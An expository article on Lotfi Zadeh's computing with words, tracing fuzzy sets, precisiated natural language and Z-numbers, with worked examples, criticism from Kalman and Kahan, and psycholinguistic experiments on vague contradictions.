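# Lotfi Zadeh's computing with words, precisiated natural language and Z-numbers

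## From fuzzy sets to computing with words, 1965 to 1999

Computing with words is a method by which a machine reasons from premises in ordinary language, such as "Mary is young", to conclusions in ordinary language. Lotfi Zadeh (1921–2017), an electrical engineer and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it under that name in 1996. It builds on fuzzy logic, which he had founded three decades earlier. He kept extending the method for most of his remaining life, first to sentences such as "most Swedes are tall" and later to statements that include an estimate of how reliable they are.

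Zadeh's work addresses the problem that everyday words have no sharp boundaries. Nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall, yet people reason well with the word. Zadeh came to the problem from control engineering. In *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, Zadeh (1999) recalled a 1961 paper in which he had observed that the theory of engineered systems worked very well on machines and poorly on economies, organisms and societies. He suspected that the cause was the mathematics, which required exact points, sets and probabilities, and he wanted "the mathematics of fuzzy or cloudy quantities" alongside it. He supplied a first version in 1965.

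### Fuzzy sets and linguistic variables

An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. In *Fuzzy sets*, Zadeh (1965) introduced sets to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1, assigned by a membership function. For example, a membership function for "tall" might assign 0 to people of 170 cm or less, 1 to people of 180 cm or more, and (h − 170)/10 to people of any height h in between. A person of 175 cm is then tall to degree 0.5 and a person of 178 cm to degree 0.8. The theory does not determine the two end points, and a basketball coach would choose different ones.

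The degree measures how well the word fits, not the probability that it applies. The first person's height is known to be 175 cm, and the word still fits only partly. Bivalent logic treats every statement as either true or false, so it cannot represent partial fit, and Zadeh needed new rules for compound phrases. In his basic scheme, "not" subtracts the degree from 1, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, and "or" takes the higher. "Very" squares the degree.

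| Height | tall | not tall | very tall | tall and not tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 173 cm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 175 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 178 cm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 180 cm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squaring works roughly as one would want in the middle of the range, where it gives a person a lower degree for "very tall" than for "tall". But 1 squared is still 1, so a person of 180 cm counts as fully "very tall", just like a person of two metres. Zadeh called the rule "a convention" that "should not be construed as a realistic approximation" to how "very" functions in a natural language. This admission matters because "very" is one of the easier words to translate, and the answers in computing with words can only be as good as the translations.

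In the early 1970s Zadeh introduced the linguistic variable, a variable whose values are words. Age, for instance, can take the values very young, young, middle-aged, old and very old, each with its own membership function. The functions of neighbouring words overlap, so a person of 45 may be middle-aged to a high degree and old to a low degree. A few words cover a scale that would otherwise need dozens of numbers, which Zadeh regarded as a form of data compression.

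### From words to words

Zadeh (1996), in *Fuzzy logic = computing with words*, turned these pieces into a general method that uses words in place of numbers. He treated a word as the label of a "granule", a clump of values grouped by similarity, and the fuzzy set for that clump as a constraint on a variable. Zadeh (1999) summarized the procedure in a book chapter also titled *Fuzzy Logic = Computing with Words*. The journal paper of the same year, which he described as an expanded and updated version of the 1996 paper, gives the fullest account, including the rules of inference and the examples.

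The procedure starts with premises and a question, all stated in words. The first step is to translate each premise into the form "X is R", where the fuzzy set R restricts the variable X. "Mary is young" becomes "the age of Mary is young". Often the variable is less obvious. For "Carol lives in a small city near San Francisco", Zadeh took X to be the place where Carol lives and R to be the overlap of two fuzzy sets, small cities and cities near San Francisco.

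Used in this way, a membership function does a different job. If Ann's height is known, the function gives the degree to which "tall" fits Ann. If nobody has measured Ann, the premise "Ann is tall" leaves 178 cm possible to degree 0.8, leaves 173 cm possible to degree 0.3, and rules out 165 cm. (Zadeh allowed for other kinds of constraint as well, including probabilistic ones, and his later work on natural language depends on them.)

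Next, the rules of fuzzy logic carry the constraints from the premises to the quantity in question, which Zadeh called propagation. The result is another fuzzy set, and the last step is to find a word or phrase whose fuzzy set is close to it. Given "Carol lives near Mary" and "Mary lives near Pat", such a system might answer that Carol lives not far from Pat.

A slightly larger case shows the arithmetic. Zadeh described an unknown function in three if-then rules. The first makes Y small when X is small, the second makes Y large when X is medium, and the third makes Y small again when X is large.

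Together the rules describe a hill that starts low, rises, and then falls again. Zadeh called this description a fuzzy graph, with three blurred patches in place of a curve. He gave no numbers for it, so this example assumes that X and Y both run from 0 to 10. In it, "small" has degree 1 at 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 5. "Medium" rises from 0 at 0 to 1 at 5 and falls back to 0 at 10, and "large" rises from 0 at 5 to 1 at 10.

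If X is 4, it is small to degree 0.2, medium to degree 0.8 and large to degree 0. Each rule applies only as far as its "if" part matches, so the first rule contributes "Y is small", capped at 0.2, the second contributes "Y is large", capped at 0.8, and the third contributes nothing. The degree to which each value of Y is possible is the higher of the two contributions. A Y of 9 is possible to degree 0.8, a Y of 8 to degree 0.6 and a Y of 0 to degree 0.2. The single word closest to this result is "large". Zadeh called this procedure the basic interpolative rule and wrote that practical applications of fuzzy logic used it more than any other.

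The input can also be a word. Told only that X is medium, a person would conclude that Y is large. The formula yields "large" at full strength, but it also leaves "small" possible up to degree 0.5, because a value such as 2.5 is medium to degree 0.5 and small to degree 0.5, so it triggers the first rule too. One can defend this as caution, but the conclusion is vaguer than the one people draw, and such extra possibilities could accumulate over a long chain of inferences.

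Zadeh himself asked how high the hill goes. To find out, he fixed a degree of membership and kept only the values that reach it. At degree 0.5, the middle patch runs from 2.5 to 7.5 in X and from 7.5 to 10 in Y, so the peak lies somewhere in that box. At degree 1, the box shrinks to the point where X is 5 and Y is 10. In words, the maximum is large and occurs where X is medium.

This may not really be computing *with* words. Vladik Kreinovich, in *Zadeh's Vision of Going from Fuzzy to Computing With Words*, pointed out that existing systems turn words into numbers, process the numbers, and turn the result back into a word. Kreinovich, who was sympathetic, thought Zadeh wanted to eliminate the intermediate numbers, and judged the field still far from doing so. He also noted that no single rule for "and" works in every field. The builders of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, fitted such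 a rule to doctors' judgments and hoped that it described human reasoning in general. It did not suit geophysics, because experts there will drill when they reasonably expect to find oil, while doctors want near certainty before they operate.

### The case for imprecision

In 1996 Zadeh gave two reasons for using words instead of numbers. The first was that the available information may be too imprecise to justify numbers. The second was that, even when numbers are available, the task may tolerate imprecision, and a looser description then makes the solution cheaper, more robust and easier to find. He often illustrated the second reason with parking, since a driver who had to position the car to the millimetre would never finish. In 1999 he added two more reasons, that some problems cannot be solved by numerical methods and that some concepts, such as causality, cannot be defined by numerical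 criteria.

His treatment of a simple bet supports the first reason and also shows its limits. A box holds black and white balls that nobody can count, but most seem to be black. Drawing a black ball wins money and drawing a white one loses money, say $10 and $20. If p is the chance of black, the average gain is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Suppose "most" has degree 0 up to 50 per cent, rises steadily to 1 at 80 per cent, and stays there. Zadeh's extension principle carries this restriction on p over to the gain. Each possible gain receives the degree of the p that produces it, or the highest such degree if several do. A gain of $4 corresponds to 80 per cent black and gets degree 1, while a loss of 50 cents corresponds to 65 per cent and gets 0.5. The average gain can therefore lie anywhere from −$5 to $10, with the low end least possible.

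Zadeh conceded that when the range straddles zero, no uncontroversial principle determines whether one should play. That seems right, because a faithful translation of "most" does not contain enough information to decide the bet, and any method that produced a firm yes would have relied on invented information.

The second reason, that using words saves computation, is harder to reconcile with Zadeh's own mathematics. The extension principle is easy to apply with one unknown, but with many, as when the question concerns the heights of a whole population, it becomes a nonlinear program, a search for the best of all possible combinations of values. Zadeh admitted that good approximate methods for this did not exist, and that without them the amount of computation could be out of proportion to the vagueness of the words. Using words did save computation for short lists of rules like the three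 above, but for reasoning with richer sentences the saving was only a hope.

### Kalman, Kahan and Zadeh's reply

Critics attacked Zadeh's programme before it was called computing with words, and he reprinted some of their criticism in 1999. Rudolf Kalman, whose filter for tracking moving objects had made him a leading figure in control theory, commented on Zadeh's first presentation of the linguistic variable in 1972. Kalman said that one could criticize the proposals "severely, ferociously, even brutally" on technical grounds, asked whether they were more than wishful thinking, and called fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". In 1975 William Kahan, a Berkeley mathematician and computer scientist whose office was a few doors from Zadeh's, called the theory "wrong, wrong, and pernicious". Kahan could think of no problem that ordinary logic would not solve better, and feared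 that fuzzy theory would encourage the sloppy thinking that had already caused so much trouble.

Zadeh answered that such critics had missed the importance of the fact that people park cars, drive in heavy traffic and summarize stories without measuring or computing anything. He argued that people work from perceptions, which are fuzzy and are described in words, so a science that handles only measurements will keep failing at such tasks. He also listed what machines of the day could not do, and later progress in AI has tested those claims.

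This only half answers Kahan. It shows that good performance is possible without explicit measurement, but not that membership functions and minimum rules have anything to do with how people achieve it, or that they are the best way for a machine to do so. Kahan was still pressing the point in 1994. According to *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, he stood up at a conference in Phoenix and spoke against Zadeh's work for three minutes, arguing that a scientific idea must contain the germ of its own refutation. By then, linguists had found a case where fuzzy logic makes a testable prediction.

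### "Tall and not tall"

Suppose Ann, at 175 cm, is tall to degree 0.5. Then "Ann is not tall" is also true to degree 0.5, and since "and" takes the lower degree, "Ann is tall and not tall" scores 0.5 as well. "Ann is tall and Ann is tall" also scores 0.5, which is reasonable because repeating a statement should not change its truth. But the philosopher Hans Kamp held in 1975 that "Ann is tall and not tall" should score 0, because a contradiction is false.

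Changing the rule for "and" does not help. Linglib's *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives*, part of an online library of linguistic theories written as formal code, states this as an impossibility result. Any rule that uses only the degrees of the two halves has the same input for both sentences, 0.5 and 0.5, so it must give the same output. One well-known alternative adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. It correctly gives the contradiction 0, but it also gives "tall and tall" 0. Multiplying the degrees gives 0.25 for both sentences, which is wrong in each case.

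Kit Fine made a similar case in the same year, and the remedy associated with both philosophers is called supervaluation. It evaluates a sentence under every reasonable sharp cut-off for "tall". Ann is tall with a cut-off at 173 cm but not with one at 177 cm, so "Ann is tall" is neither true nor false outright. No cut-off makes her both tall and not tall, so the contradiction "Ann is tall and not tall" is false under all of them. Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in language*, traced linguists' lack of interest in fuzzy logic to arguments of this kind.

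The argument depends on the premise that "tall and not tall" is plainly false of someone like Ann. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, tested this on 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada. They showed the students a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and asked them to mark statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". For the man of 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 cm), 44.7 per cent marked "tall and not tall" as true and 40.8 per cent as false. Acceptance was highest for this man and lower for men who were clearly tall or clearly short, the same pattern as in the last column of the table above.

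Kamp's premise is therefore shaky, at least as a description of how people talk. The same data are also awkward for Zadeh. Under his minimum rule, a conjunction can never be truer than its less true half, yet 44.7 per cent of the students accepted that the man was "tall and not tall", while only 25.0 per cent accepted that he was not tall. About a third of those who accepted the whole sentence had marked both of its halves false. Alxatib and Pelletier attributed this to listeners taking "tall" in a strict sense when it stands alone, and in a looser sense when the strict one would make the sentence nonsense.

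Sauerland tried to rebuild the case against fuzzy logic without Kamp's premise. He asked people to rate sentences from 0 to 100, using two unrelated borderline statements, A and B. "A and not A" scored 43 on average and "B and not A" scored 26, although the separate parts all scored between 42 and 47. If only degrees of truth matter, the two combinations should score about the same. Bob van Tiel, in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), was not convinced. He had some reason for doubt, because "A and not B" scored 43, as fuzzy logic predicts, and no existing theory explains why "B and not A" should score 26.

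Van Tiel therefore ran a larger test, in which he showed 288 people circles that varied in size and redness. He worked out membership functions for "big" and "red" from their answers and used the minimum rule to predict their other answers. The predictions correlated well with judgments of sentences such as "the circle is big and not red" (0.81) but badly with judgments of "the circle is big and not big" (0.24). This is better evidence than the single pair of sentences in Sauerland's study, and it shows that the rule fails on contradictions.

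More recent work also favours the minimum rule for ordinary sentences. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, had people rate how well an adjective fitted each of eight items, and then rate sentences such as "all of the students are tall". If one student is tall to degree 0.8 and another to degree 0.6, the minimum rule gives 0.6 for the pair, multiplication gives 0.48, and the add-and-subtract rule gives 0.4. The minimum rule came closest to people's answers, while the other two did worse on some sentences than a constant guess of 0.5. This does not establish that truth comes in degrees, because Cremers and Kalvelyte also proved that, for the sentences they tested, a theory that assigns probabilities to sharp but unknown cut-offs makes the same predictions.

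The contradictions are the more serious finding for a programme that computes with sentences. If listeners adjust the meaning of "tall" to suit the sentence, a system cannot look up a fixed membership function for each word and calculate the rest by arithmetic. Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2013), in *Acceptable contradictions*, proposed a repair that stays close to fuzzy logic but gives up the principle that the degree of truth of an "and" sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. That principle also made Zadeh's rules easy to compute.

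## Precisiated natural language, 2001 to 2004

The premises in Zadeh's 1996 scheme mostly concerned a single thing, such as Mary's age or the place where Carol lives. "Most Swedes are tall" is harder to handle because it restricts the heights of all Swedes taken together without restricting the height of any particular Swede. People readily draw conclusions from it, and Zadeh wanted machines to do the same. He sketched a method in *A New Direction in AI*, a 2001 article in AI Magazine. The sequel in the same magazine, *Precisiated Natural Language (PNL)* (2004), gives a fuller account.

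"Precisiation" is Zadeh's word for translating a sentence into a form a machine can compute with. Precisiated natural language, or PNL, consists of the sentences that allow such a translation, together with rules for reasoning from them. Zadeh described the 2004 article as an outline of basic ideas "rather than a definitive theory".

### Generalized constraints

PNL translates sentences into generalized constraints, which have the form "X isr R". R restricts the variable X, and the letter r stands for the manner in which it does so. (Zadeh pronounced "isr" as "ezar".) In 1999 Zadeh had listed ten types of constraint and left room for more. These four are the most useful for following his examples:

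| Type | Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Mary is young | Mary's age is young |
| Probability | X is normally distributed with mean m and variance σ² | X isp N(m, σ²) |
| Degree of truth | John is proficient in English, French and German | John's proficiency isv (English 1, French 0.7, German 0.6) |
| Usuality | Robert usually returns from work at about 6 PM | Robert's time of return isu about 6 PM |

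Possibility and degree of truth are easy to confuse because both attach numbers between 0 and 1 to a list of values. Possibility applies to Mary's age because she has only one, while degree of truth applies to John's languages because he can speak several. If the premises are that Mary is young and that she is over 25, both restrict the same age, and the system keeps the overlap. In the lecture slides *Granular Computing and Rough Set Theory*, Zadeh (2007) gave "Robert resided in London from 1985 to 1990" as a constraint of the degree-of-truth type, since it holds for every year in the period. If a further premise put Robert in London from 1995 to 1998, the system would have to combine the two periods. A system that treated them as possibilities would find no overlap and report a contradiction.

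A usuality constraint combines possibility with probability. "Robert usually returns at about 6 PM" means that the probability of his returning at about 6 is "usually". Here "usually" is a fuzzy set of probabilities, in which high probabilities have a greater degree of membership than low ones.

Zadeh claimed that this language could express much more than predicate logic or database languages such as SQL. The claim is plausible for predicate logic, which has standard quantifiers for "all" and "some" but not for "most" or "usually". But a language for reasoning also needs rules of inference. In 1999 most of Zadeh's rules covered only possibility constraints, and he acknowledged that they still needed to be extended to the other types.

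### Two dictionaries and two databases

PNL has four parts. The first is a dictionary that pairs sentences with generalized constraints, so that "most Swedes are tall" becomes "the proportion of tall people among Swedes is most". The second is a dictionary that pairs constraints with protoforms, which are abstract patterns that leave out the subject matter. "Most Swedes are tall" and "few professors are rich" both have the protoform "Q As are Bs". The third part is a database of deduction rules, and the fourth is a database of knowledge about the world.

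In his 2007 slides Zadeh merged the two dictionaries into one with three columns. The entry for "Lily is young" has "Age(Lily) is young" in the second column and "A(B) is C" in the third. He also applied protoforms to whole decisions. In one example, Alan has severe back pain and can live with it or have an operation that will leave him either free of pain or paralyzed. Zadeh assigned the same protoform to decisions about a divorce, a new job and the American troop surge in Iraq, since each is a choice between the status quo and a gamble that could turn out better or worse.

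The advantage of protoforms is that a single rule covers every sentence with the same pattern. One of Zadeh's rules is a syllogism:

- Q₁ As are Bs
- Q₂ (As that are Bs) are Cs
- therefore Q₁ × Q₂ As are both Bs and Cs

He applied it to two premises. He translated "overeating causes obesity" as "most of those who overeat become obese", and "overeating and obesity cause high blood pressure" as "most of those who overeat and are obese have high blood pressure". Suppose that "most" has degree 0 for shares up to 0.5, and that the degree rises steadily to 1 at 0.75 and stays there. Two shares of 0.75 multiply to about 0.56, so both premises can be fully true when only 56 per cent of overeaters are obese and have high blood pressure. With a third link of the same kind, the figure falls to 42 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

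The arithmetic is correct, but the translation is doubtful. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never develop it, so "causes" does not mean "is followed in most cases by". Zadeh replaced a statement about causes with one about proportions before applying any rule, and no later step could reveal the change.

### The average height of Swedes

Zadeh's best-known test problem has one premise, "most Swedes are tall", and one question, "What is the average height of Swedes?" To solve it, a system first needs a way to count tall people when tallness comes in degrees. Zadeh used the sigma count, which adds up the degrees of membership. With the earlier definition of "tall", which rises from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 180 cm, four people of 165, 175, 178 and 185 cm are tall to degrees 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Their sigma count is 2.3, so the proportion of tall people is 2.3/4, or 0.575. If these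 four people were the whole population of Sweden, the premise would be true to degree 0.3, because "most" fits a proportion of 0.575 to that degree.

The actual heights h₁, …, h_N are unknown, so the system has to consider every population that might exist. In Zadeh's formulation, the degree to which an average height v is possible is

maximum of μ_most((μ_tall(h₁) + … + μ_tall(h_N)) / N)

over all heights for which (h₁ + … + h_N)/N = v. Here μ_tall and μ_most are the membership functions of "tall" and "most". In words, the system takes a candidate average, searches all the populations that have this average, and finds the one that fits the premise best. The average receives the degree of that best fit.

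The four people above have an average height of 175.75 cm and fit the premise poorly. Three people of 180 cm and one of 163 cm have the same average, but three quarters of them are fully tall, so they satisfy the premise to degree 1. An average of 175.75 cm is therefore fully possible.

Suppose that heights can range from 140 to 220 cm. For averages up to 180 cm, the best-fitting population contains only people who are 140 cm or 180 cm tall. Making anyone taller than 180 cm would raise the average without adding to the count of tall people. Raising someone from 140 to 175 cm takes 35 of the 40 cm needed to make that person fully tall, but adds only half as much to the count. If the share of people at 180 cm is p, the average is 140 + 40p.

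| Average height | Largest possible proportion of tall people | Possibility of this average |
|---|---|---|
| 160 cm | 0.5 | 0 |
| 165 cm | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 168 cm | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 170 cm | 0.75 | 1 |
| 180 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 220 cm | 1 | 1 |

The possibility is 0 up to an average of 160 cm, rises in a straight line to 1 at 170 cm, and stays at 1 up to 220 cm. It reaches 1 at 170 cm because the premise would be fully true if three quarters of Swedes were 180 cm tall and the rest 140 cm, which gives an average of 170 cm. The premise would also be fully true if every Swede were 220 cm tall.

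The inference is valid but establishes very little. An average of 170 cm is fully possible even though a person of 170 cm is not tall to any degree. The upper limit is the top of the assumed range of heights, and the lower limit depends on the bottom of that range. If heights could go down to 100 cm, every average from 160 cm upward would be fully possible.

Most people would give a much narrower answer, because they know that heights cluster around an average. Suppose heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The premise is then fully true only if the average is at least about 180 cm, and not true to any degree if the average is 175 cm or less. This result is close to what a person would conclude, but much of it comes from knowledge of human bodies, not from the sentence. Zadeh's 2007 slides replaced the list of individual heights with a density function, which gives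 the share of Swedes at each height. This is more convenient for a large population, but he left the function unknown, so populations very close to the extreme ones remain possible.

Extra premises narrow the range of possible averages, and Zadeh's second version of the problem supplies some. Suppose, for example, that at most one Swede in ten is shorter than 160 cm and at most one in ten is taller than 190 cm. The fully possible averages then run from 173 to 193 cm, a range of 20 cm instead of 50. Each new premise also makes the search harder, and people may no longer be able to do it by hand. Zadeh suggested in 1999 that neural networks or evolutionary algorithms might find approximate solutions.

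### Is Robert home?

In another of Zadeh's problems, the premise is that Robert usually returns from work at about 6 PM, and the task is to find the probability that he is home at 6:15. The premise becomes "the probability that Robert's time of return is about 6 PM is usually", which has the protoform "Prob(X is A) is B". The question has the protoform "Prob(Y is C) is what?"

Zadeh had a rule for inferring the probability of one event from the probability of another when both concern the same variable. In this problem the variables differ, because X is the time Robert returns and Y is where he is at 6:15. Someone has to add to the world knowledge database that Robert is home at 6:15 if he returned by then and has not gone out again. If he stays in, the question then concerns only X, and the answer is the probability that he returns by 6:15.

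The rule then works much like the search in the Swedes problem, but it covers every possible pattern of return times instead of every possible population. Suppose that "usually" has the same membership function as "most" above, and that "about 6" has degree 1 at 6:00 and falls steadily to 0 at 5:45 and 6:15. Evenings when Robert returns after 6:15 then contribute nothing to the premise, so the evenings when he is back by 6:15 must be frequent enough on their own to satisfy "usually". The answer is therefore that he is usually home.

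If "about 6" instead falls to 0 at 5:30 and 6:30, a return just after 6:15 still counts as "about 6" to a degree of almost 0.5. Robert could return at exactly 6:00 on half of his working days and just after 6:15 on the other half, and the premise would still be almost fully true. Every probability above one half is then fully possible, so the system can barely determine whether Robert is more likely to be home than not. The whole difference comes from a 15-minute change in the definition of "about", which the premise does not specify.

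The missing fact about Robert is so obvious that people supply it without noticing. A machine would have to pick it out of a large database as the fact that connects the premise with the question. One example in Zadeh's slides shows how much people can supply this way. The problem is to estimate the age difference between Vera and Pat. Vera has a son in his late twenties and a daughter in her late thirties. Pat has a daughter close to thirty and has practised as a dermatologist for close to 20 years. Zadeh added two facts by hand, that people bear children between about 16 and 42 and that they start to practise between about 20 and 40.

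If "late thirties" means 37 to 39 and "late twenties" means 27 to 29, Vera must be between 53 and 71. If Pat's daughter is 29 and Pat has practised for 19 years, Pat must be between 45 and 59. Vera could therefore be anywhere from 6 years younger than Pat to 26 years older. This range depends on assumptions that Zadeh did not list. The limits on childbearing apply to Pat only if Pat is a woman, and to either of them only if the children are not adopted. A dermatologist could also hardly start to practise at 20. That error could matter in another problem, but it does not affect the result here because the daughter's age already rules out a Pat of 39.

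### Who does the translating

Zadeh considered PNL suitable for problems with few premises and short chains of reasoning, and did not intend it for processing or summarizing text. These limits make sense given how quickly the conclusions above became vague. He also accepted that PNL could not translate every sentence.

A more basic limit is that PNL begins with sentences that somebody has already understood. Zadeh still accepted this a decade later, writing in his chapter of *Fifty Years of Fuzzy Logic and its Applications*, edited by Tamir, Rishe and Kandel (2015), that his theory took the understanding of meaning "for granted" and that what mattered was precisiation. This is reasonable when a human analyst interprets the sentences, but a machine that is supposed to reason from ordinary language must also understand them, which is a large part of the task.

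In Zadeh's 1999 account of translation, the analyst has a lot of work to do. To translate "Carol lives in a small city near San Francisco", the analyst first designs what Zadeh called an explanatory database. It contains a table of people and where they live, a table of the degree to which each city is small, and a table of the degree to which any two cities are near each other. The analyst then writes one procedure that looks up the variable and another that computes the restriction on it. These two procedures make up the meaning of the sentence. Zadeh noted that some sentences take far more effort to translate than others. "Mary is young" is much easier than a sentence about how unlikely it is that the price of oil will rise substantially in the near future.

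The analyst also has to decide which variable the sentence restricts. In the chapter in the volume by Tamir and colleagues, Zadeh called this choice largely subjective, though he thought people usually agree on it. Their agreement does not give a programmer a procedure to implement.

Zadeh had known about this difficulty for more than twenty years when he published the 2004 article. His earlier language for representing meaning was PRUF, short for "Possibilistic Relational Universal Fuzzy" (Zadeh, 1977, *PRUF*). In *Test-Score Semantics for Natural Languages and Meaning Representation via PRUF*, Zadeh (1982) stated that almost any sentence could be translated into PRUF, but conceded that this generality made it difficult to write a program that could do the translation "without recourse to human assistance".

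PNL's dictionaries do not remove the difficulty. People constantly produce new sentences, so no finite list of entries can cover them, and something has to generate new entries. In 2007 Zadeh called the dictionary "algorithmic", which suggests a procedure for generating entries, but he illustrated it with an entry that was already complete.

In *Generalization and Formalization of Precisiation Language with Applications to Human-Robot Interaction*, Nakama, Muñoz and Ruspini argued that the target language's generalized constraints suit sentences that describe perceptions, such as "Mary is young", but not sentences about actions, such as "bring the box to the room". It is hard to say which variable a command restricts. They built a formal language out of subjects, verbs, objects and adverbial phrases, so that a user can instruct a robot to deliver a box from one room to another.

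This language avoids the translation problem by limiting what the user can write. In the simplest example from Nakama and colleagues, the only verbs are "find", "deliver", "go", "move" and "press", and each basic command corresponds directly to a piece of code the robot can run. Larger vocabularies are possible, but a person has to build them and connect each basic action to code.

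## Z-numbers and the systems that were built, from 2010

Zadeh's last major proposal left translation to people and extended what a translated sentence could convey. A usuality constraint can express that Robert usually returns at about 6 PM, but people attach many other degrees of confidence to what they say. In *A Note on Z-numbers*, Zadeh (2011) proposed writing such statements as a pair (A, B), where A is a fuzzy value and B describes how reliable that value is. For example, he asked for the sum of (about 45 minutes, very sure) and (about 30 minutes, sure).

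### What B measures

B restricts the probability that X is A. Because A is fuzzy, this probability is an average in which each possible value contributes its degree of membership, weighted by how likely the value is:

P(X is A) = μ_A(x₁)p(x₁) + … + μ_A(x_n)p(x_n)

Suppose "about 45" has degree 1 at 45 minutes, 0.5 at 40 and 50 minutes, and 0 elsewhere. If a trip takes 30, 45 or 60 minutes with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability that it takes "about 45" is 0.8. Suppose also "very sure" rises from degree 0 at a probability of 0.7 to degree 1 at 0.9 and stays there. This distribution of travel times then fits the Z-number to degree 0.5.

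Many other patterns fit as well or better, and the speaker does not know which is right. In *On a View of Zadeh's Z-Numbers*, Yager (2012) therefore described a Z-number as a possibility distribution over probability distributions. In a patent setting out the method, Zadeh added the condition that each distribution's mean should match the centre of A. The distributions used below for the sum meet this condition.

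Zadeh's examples use B for both frequency and confidence. He gave the travel time from Berkeley to San Francisco as (about 30 minutes, usually) and the population of Spain as (about 45 million, quite sure). Travel times vary from day to day, so one could check "usually" by timing many trips. Spain has only one population at any moment, so "quite sure" describes the speaker's state of mind. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

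### Adding two travel times

The fuzzy value of the sum is the easy part to compute. Let "about 30" have degree 1 at 30 minutes, 0.5 at 25 and 35, and 0 elsewhere. The extension principle then gives "about 75", with degree 1 at 75 minutes and 0.5 at 65, 70, 80 and 85.

The reliability of the sum depends on the unknown distributions, so the system has to try possible ones. One possible pair is the distribution above for the first trip and, for the second, 20, 30 or 40 minutes with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second trip is then "about 30" with probability 0.8. If "sure" rises from 0 at a probability of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8, this distribution fits to degree 1. The pair's degree is the lower of the two degrees, which is 0.5.

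If the two times are independent, the total is exactly 75 minutes with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With a further probability of 0.18 it is 65, 70, 80 or 85 minutes, which count half. The total is therefore "about 75" with probability 0.64 + 0.09, or 0.73, and a reliability of 0.73 is possible to degree at least 0.5. (If the degrees fell in straight lines, to 0 at 10 minutes from each peak, the same distributions would give 0.775.)

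The degree could be higher than 0.5, because a better-fitting pair might also produce 0.73. Nor can the system save work by keeping only the two probabilities of 0.8 and discarding the distributions behind them. In each row of this table, the three times have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and each trip matches its description with probability 0.8:

| First trip (minutes) | Second trip (minutes) | Probability that the total is "about 75" |
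|---|---|---|
| 5, 45, 85 | 10, 30, 50 | 0.64 |
| 30, 45, 60 | 20, 30, 40 | 0.73 |
| 35, 45, 55 | 20, 30, 40 | 0.82 |

The total is more reliable when the errors are small enough to cancel or to stay within "about 75". Turaev, Sarmin and Fong proved in *Reliability-Aware Z-Grammars and Z-Automata over a Credible-Grade Semiring* (2026) that, for independent quantities, the probability for the sum is at least the product of the two separate probabilities. In the top row, it equals that product.

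With this limit, one can finish Zadeh's example by hand. For "very sure" and "sure" both to hold fully, the separate probabilities must be at least 0.9 and 0.8, so the reliability of the total is at least 0.72. For both to hold to degree 0.5, the probabilities must be at least 0.8 and 0.7, which gives at least 0.56. A reliability below 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, does not fit the premises. Since the premises also allow both descriptions to be right every time, B for the total rises from 0 at 0.42 to 1 at 0.72 and stays at 1 above that. A reliability of 0.73 is therefore fully possible, although the pair of distributions above supported it only to degree 0.5. The closest everyday answer is roughly "about 75 minutes, fairly sure".

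This answer assumes that the two trips are independent, which is not the worst case in this example, although Zadeh described independence as a worst-case assumption. If the first trip goes wrong on one day in every five and the second goes wrong on a different one, both go as described on only 60 per cent of days. If the errors are large, the reliability is then 0.6 instead of 0.64. Traffic or weather could instead make both trips go wrong on the same days, which would raise the reliability.

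### Shortcuts

Few problems have such a convenient limit. In general, a system has to search through pairs of distributions, and even ten candidates for each of five stages of a journey make 100,000 combinations. Zadeh acknowledged that problems with Z-numbers were "easy to state but far from easy to solve" and suggested two simplifications.

Zadeh suggested assuming that every distribution is a bell curve. The mean is fixed, so each reliability determines a single curve. With the straight-line versions of "about 45" and "about 30", a reliability of 0.8 means a standard deviation of about 2.5 minutes for each trip, and the total is "about 75" with probability 0.86. No search is necessary, but the assumption rules out the occasional very long delay, which is often what a traveller wants to allow for. Zadeh also suggested replacing A with an ordinary interval and multiplying the two reliabilities.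 For the two trips, this gives the same B as the full search because the worst case happens to be the product, but it loses the gradual boundary of "about 45".

A more drastic shortcut removes B altogether. *A Decade of the Z-Numbers*, a review by Banerjee, Pal and Pal (2022), traces it to Kang and colleagues, who reduced B to a single reliability value and multiplied the values in A by its square root to get an ordinary fuzzy number. At a reliability of 0.81, "about 50 minutes" becomes "about 45 minutes", the same result as for "about 45 minutes" at a reliability of 1. The conversion therefore makes a doubtful estimate look like a firm but shorter one. That may be acceptable for ranking options where more is better, but it makes no sense for a travel time.

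Rafik Aliev and colleagues kept both components. They worked out addition, subtraction, multiplication and division for Z-numbers with a finite list of values, and extended the method to continuous ones in *The arithmetic of continuous Z-numbers* (2016). Their procedure takes a series of reliability values from each B, uses optimization to find a distribution that matches each value, and combines the distributions pair by pair. This stays much closer to Zadeh's definition but needs far more computation. It can also miss possibilities if it keeps only one distribution for each reliability value, since the same two values give three different results in the table above.

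Reducing the computation that Z-numbers require was still a research problem in 2026. *An Outline of New Approach to Computation with Z-Numbers* (2026) proposed working with the lowest and highest probabilities that the premises allow, instead of combining every pair of distributions. Turaev and colleagues used pairs of plain numbers to attach reliabilities to the rules of a grammar, and left the extension to full Z-numbers as an open problem.

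### When certainty removes the "about"

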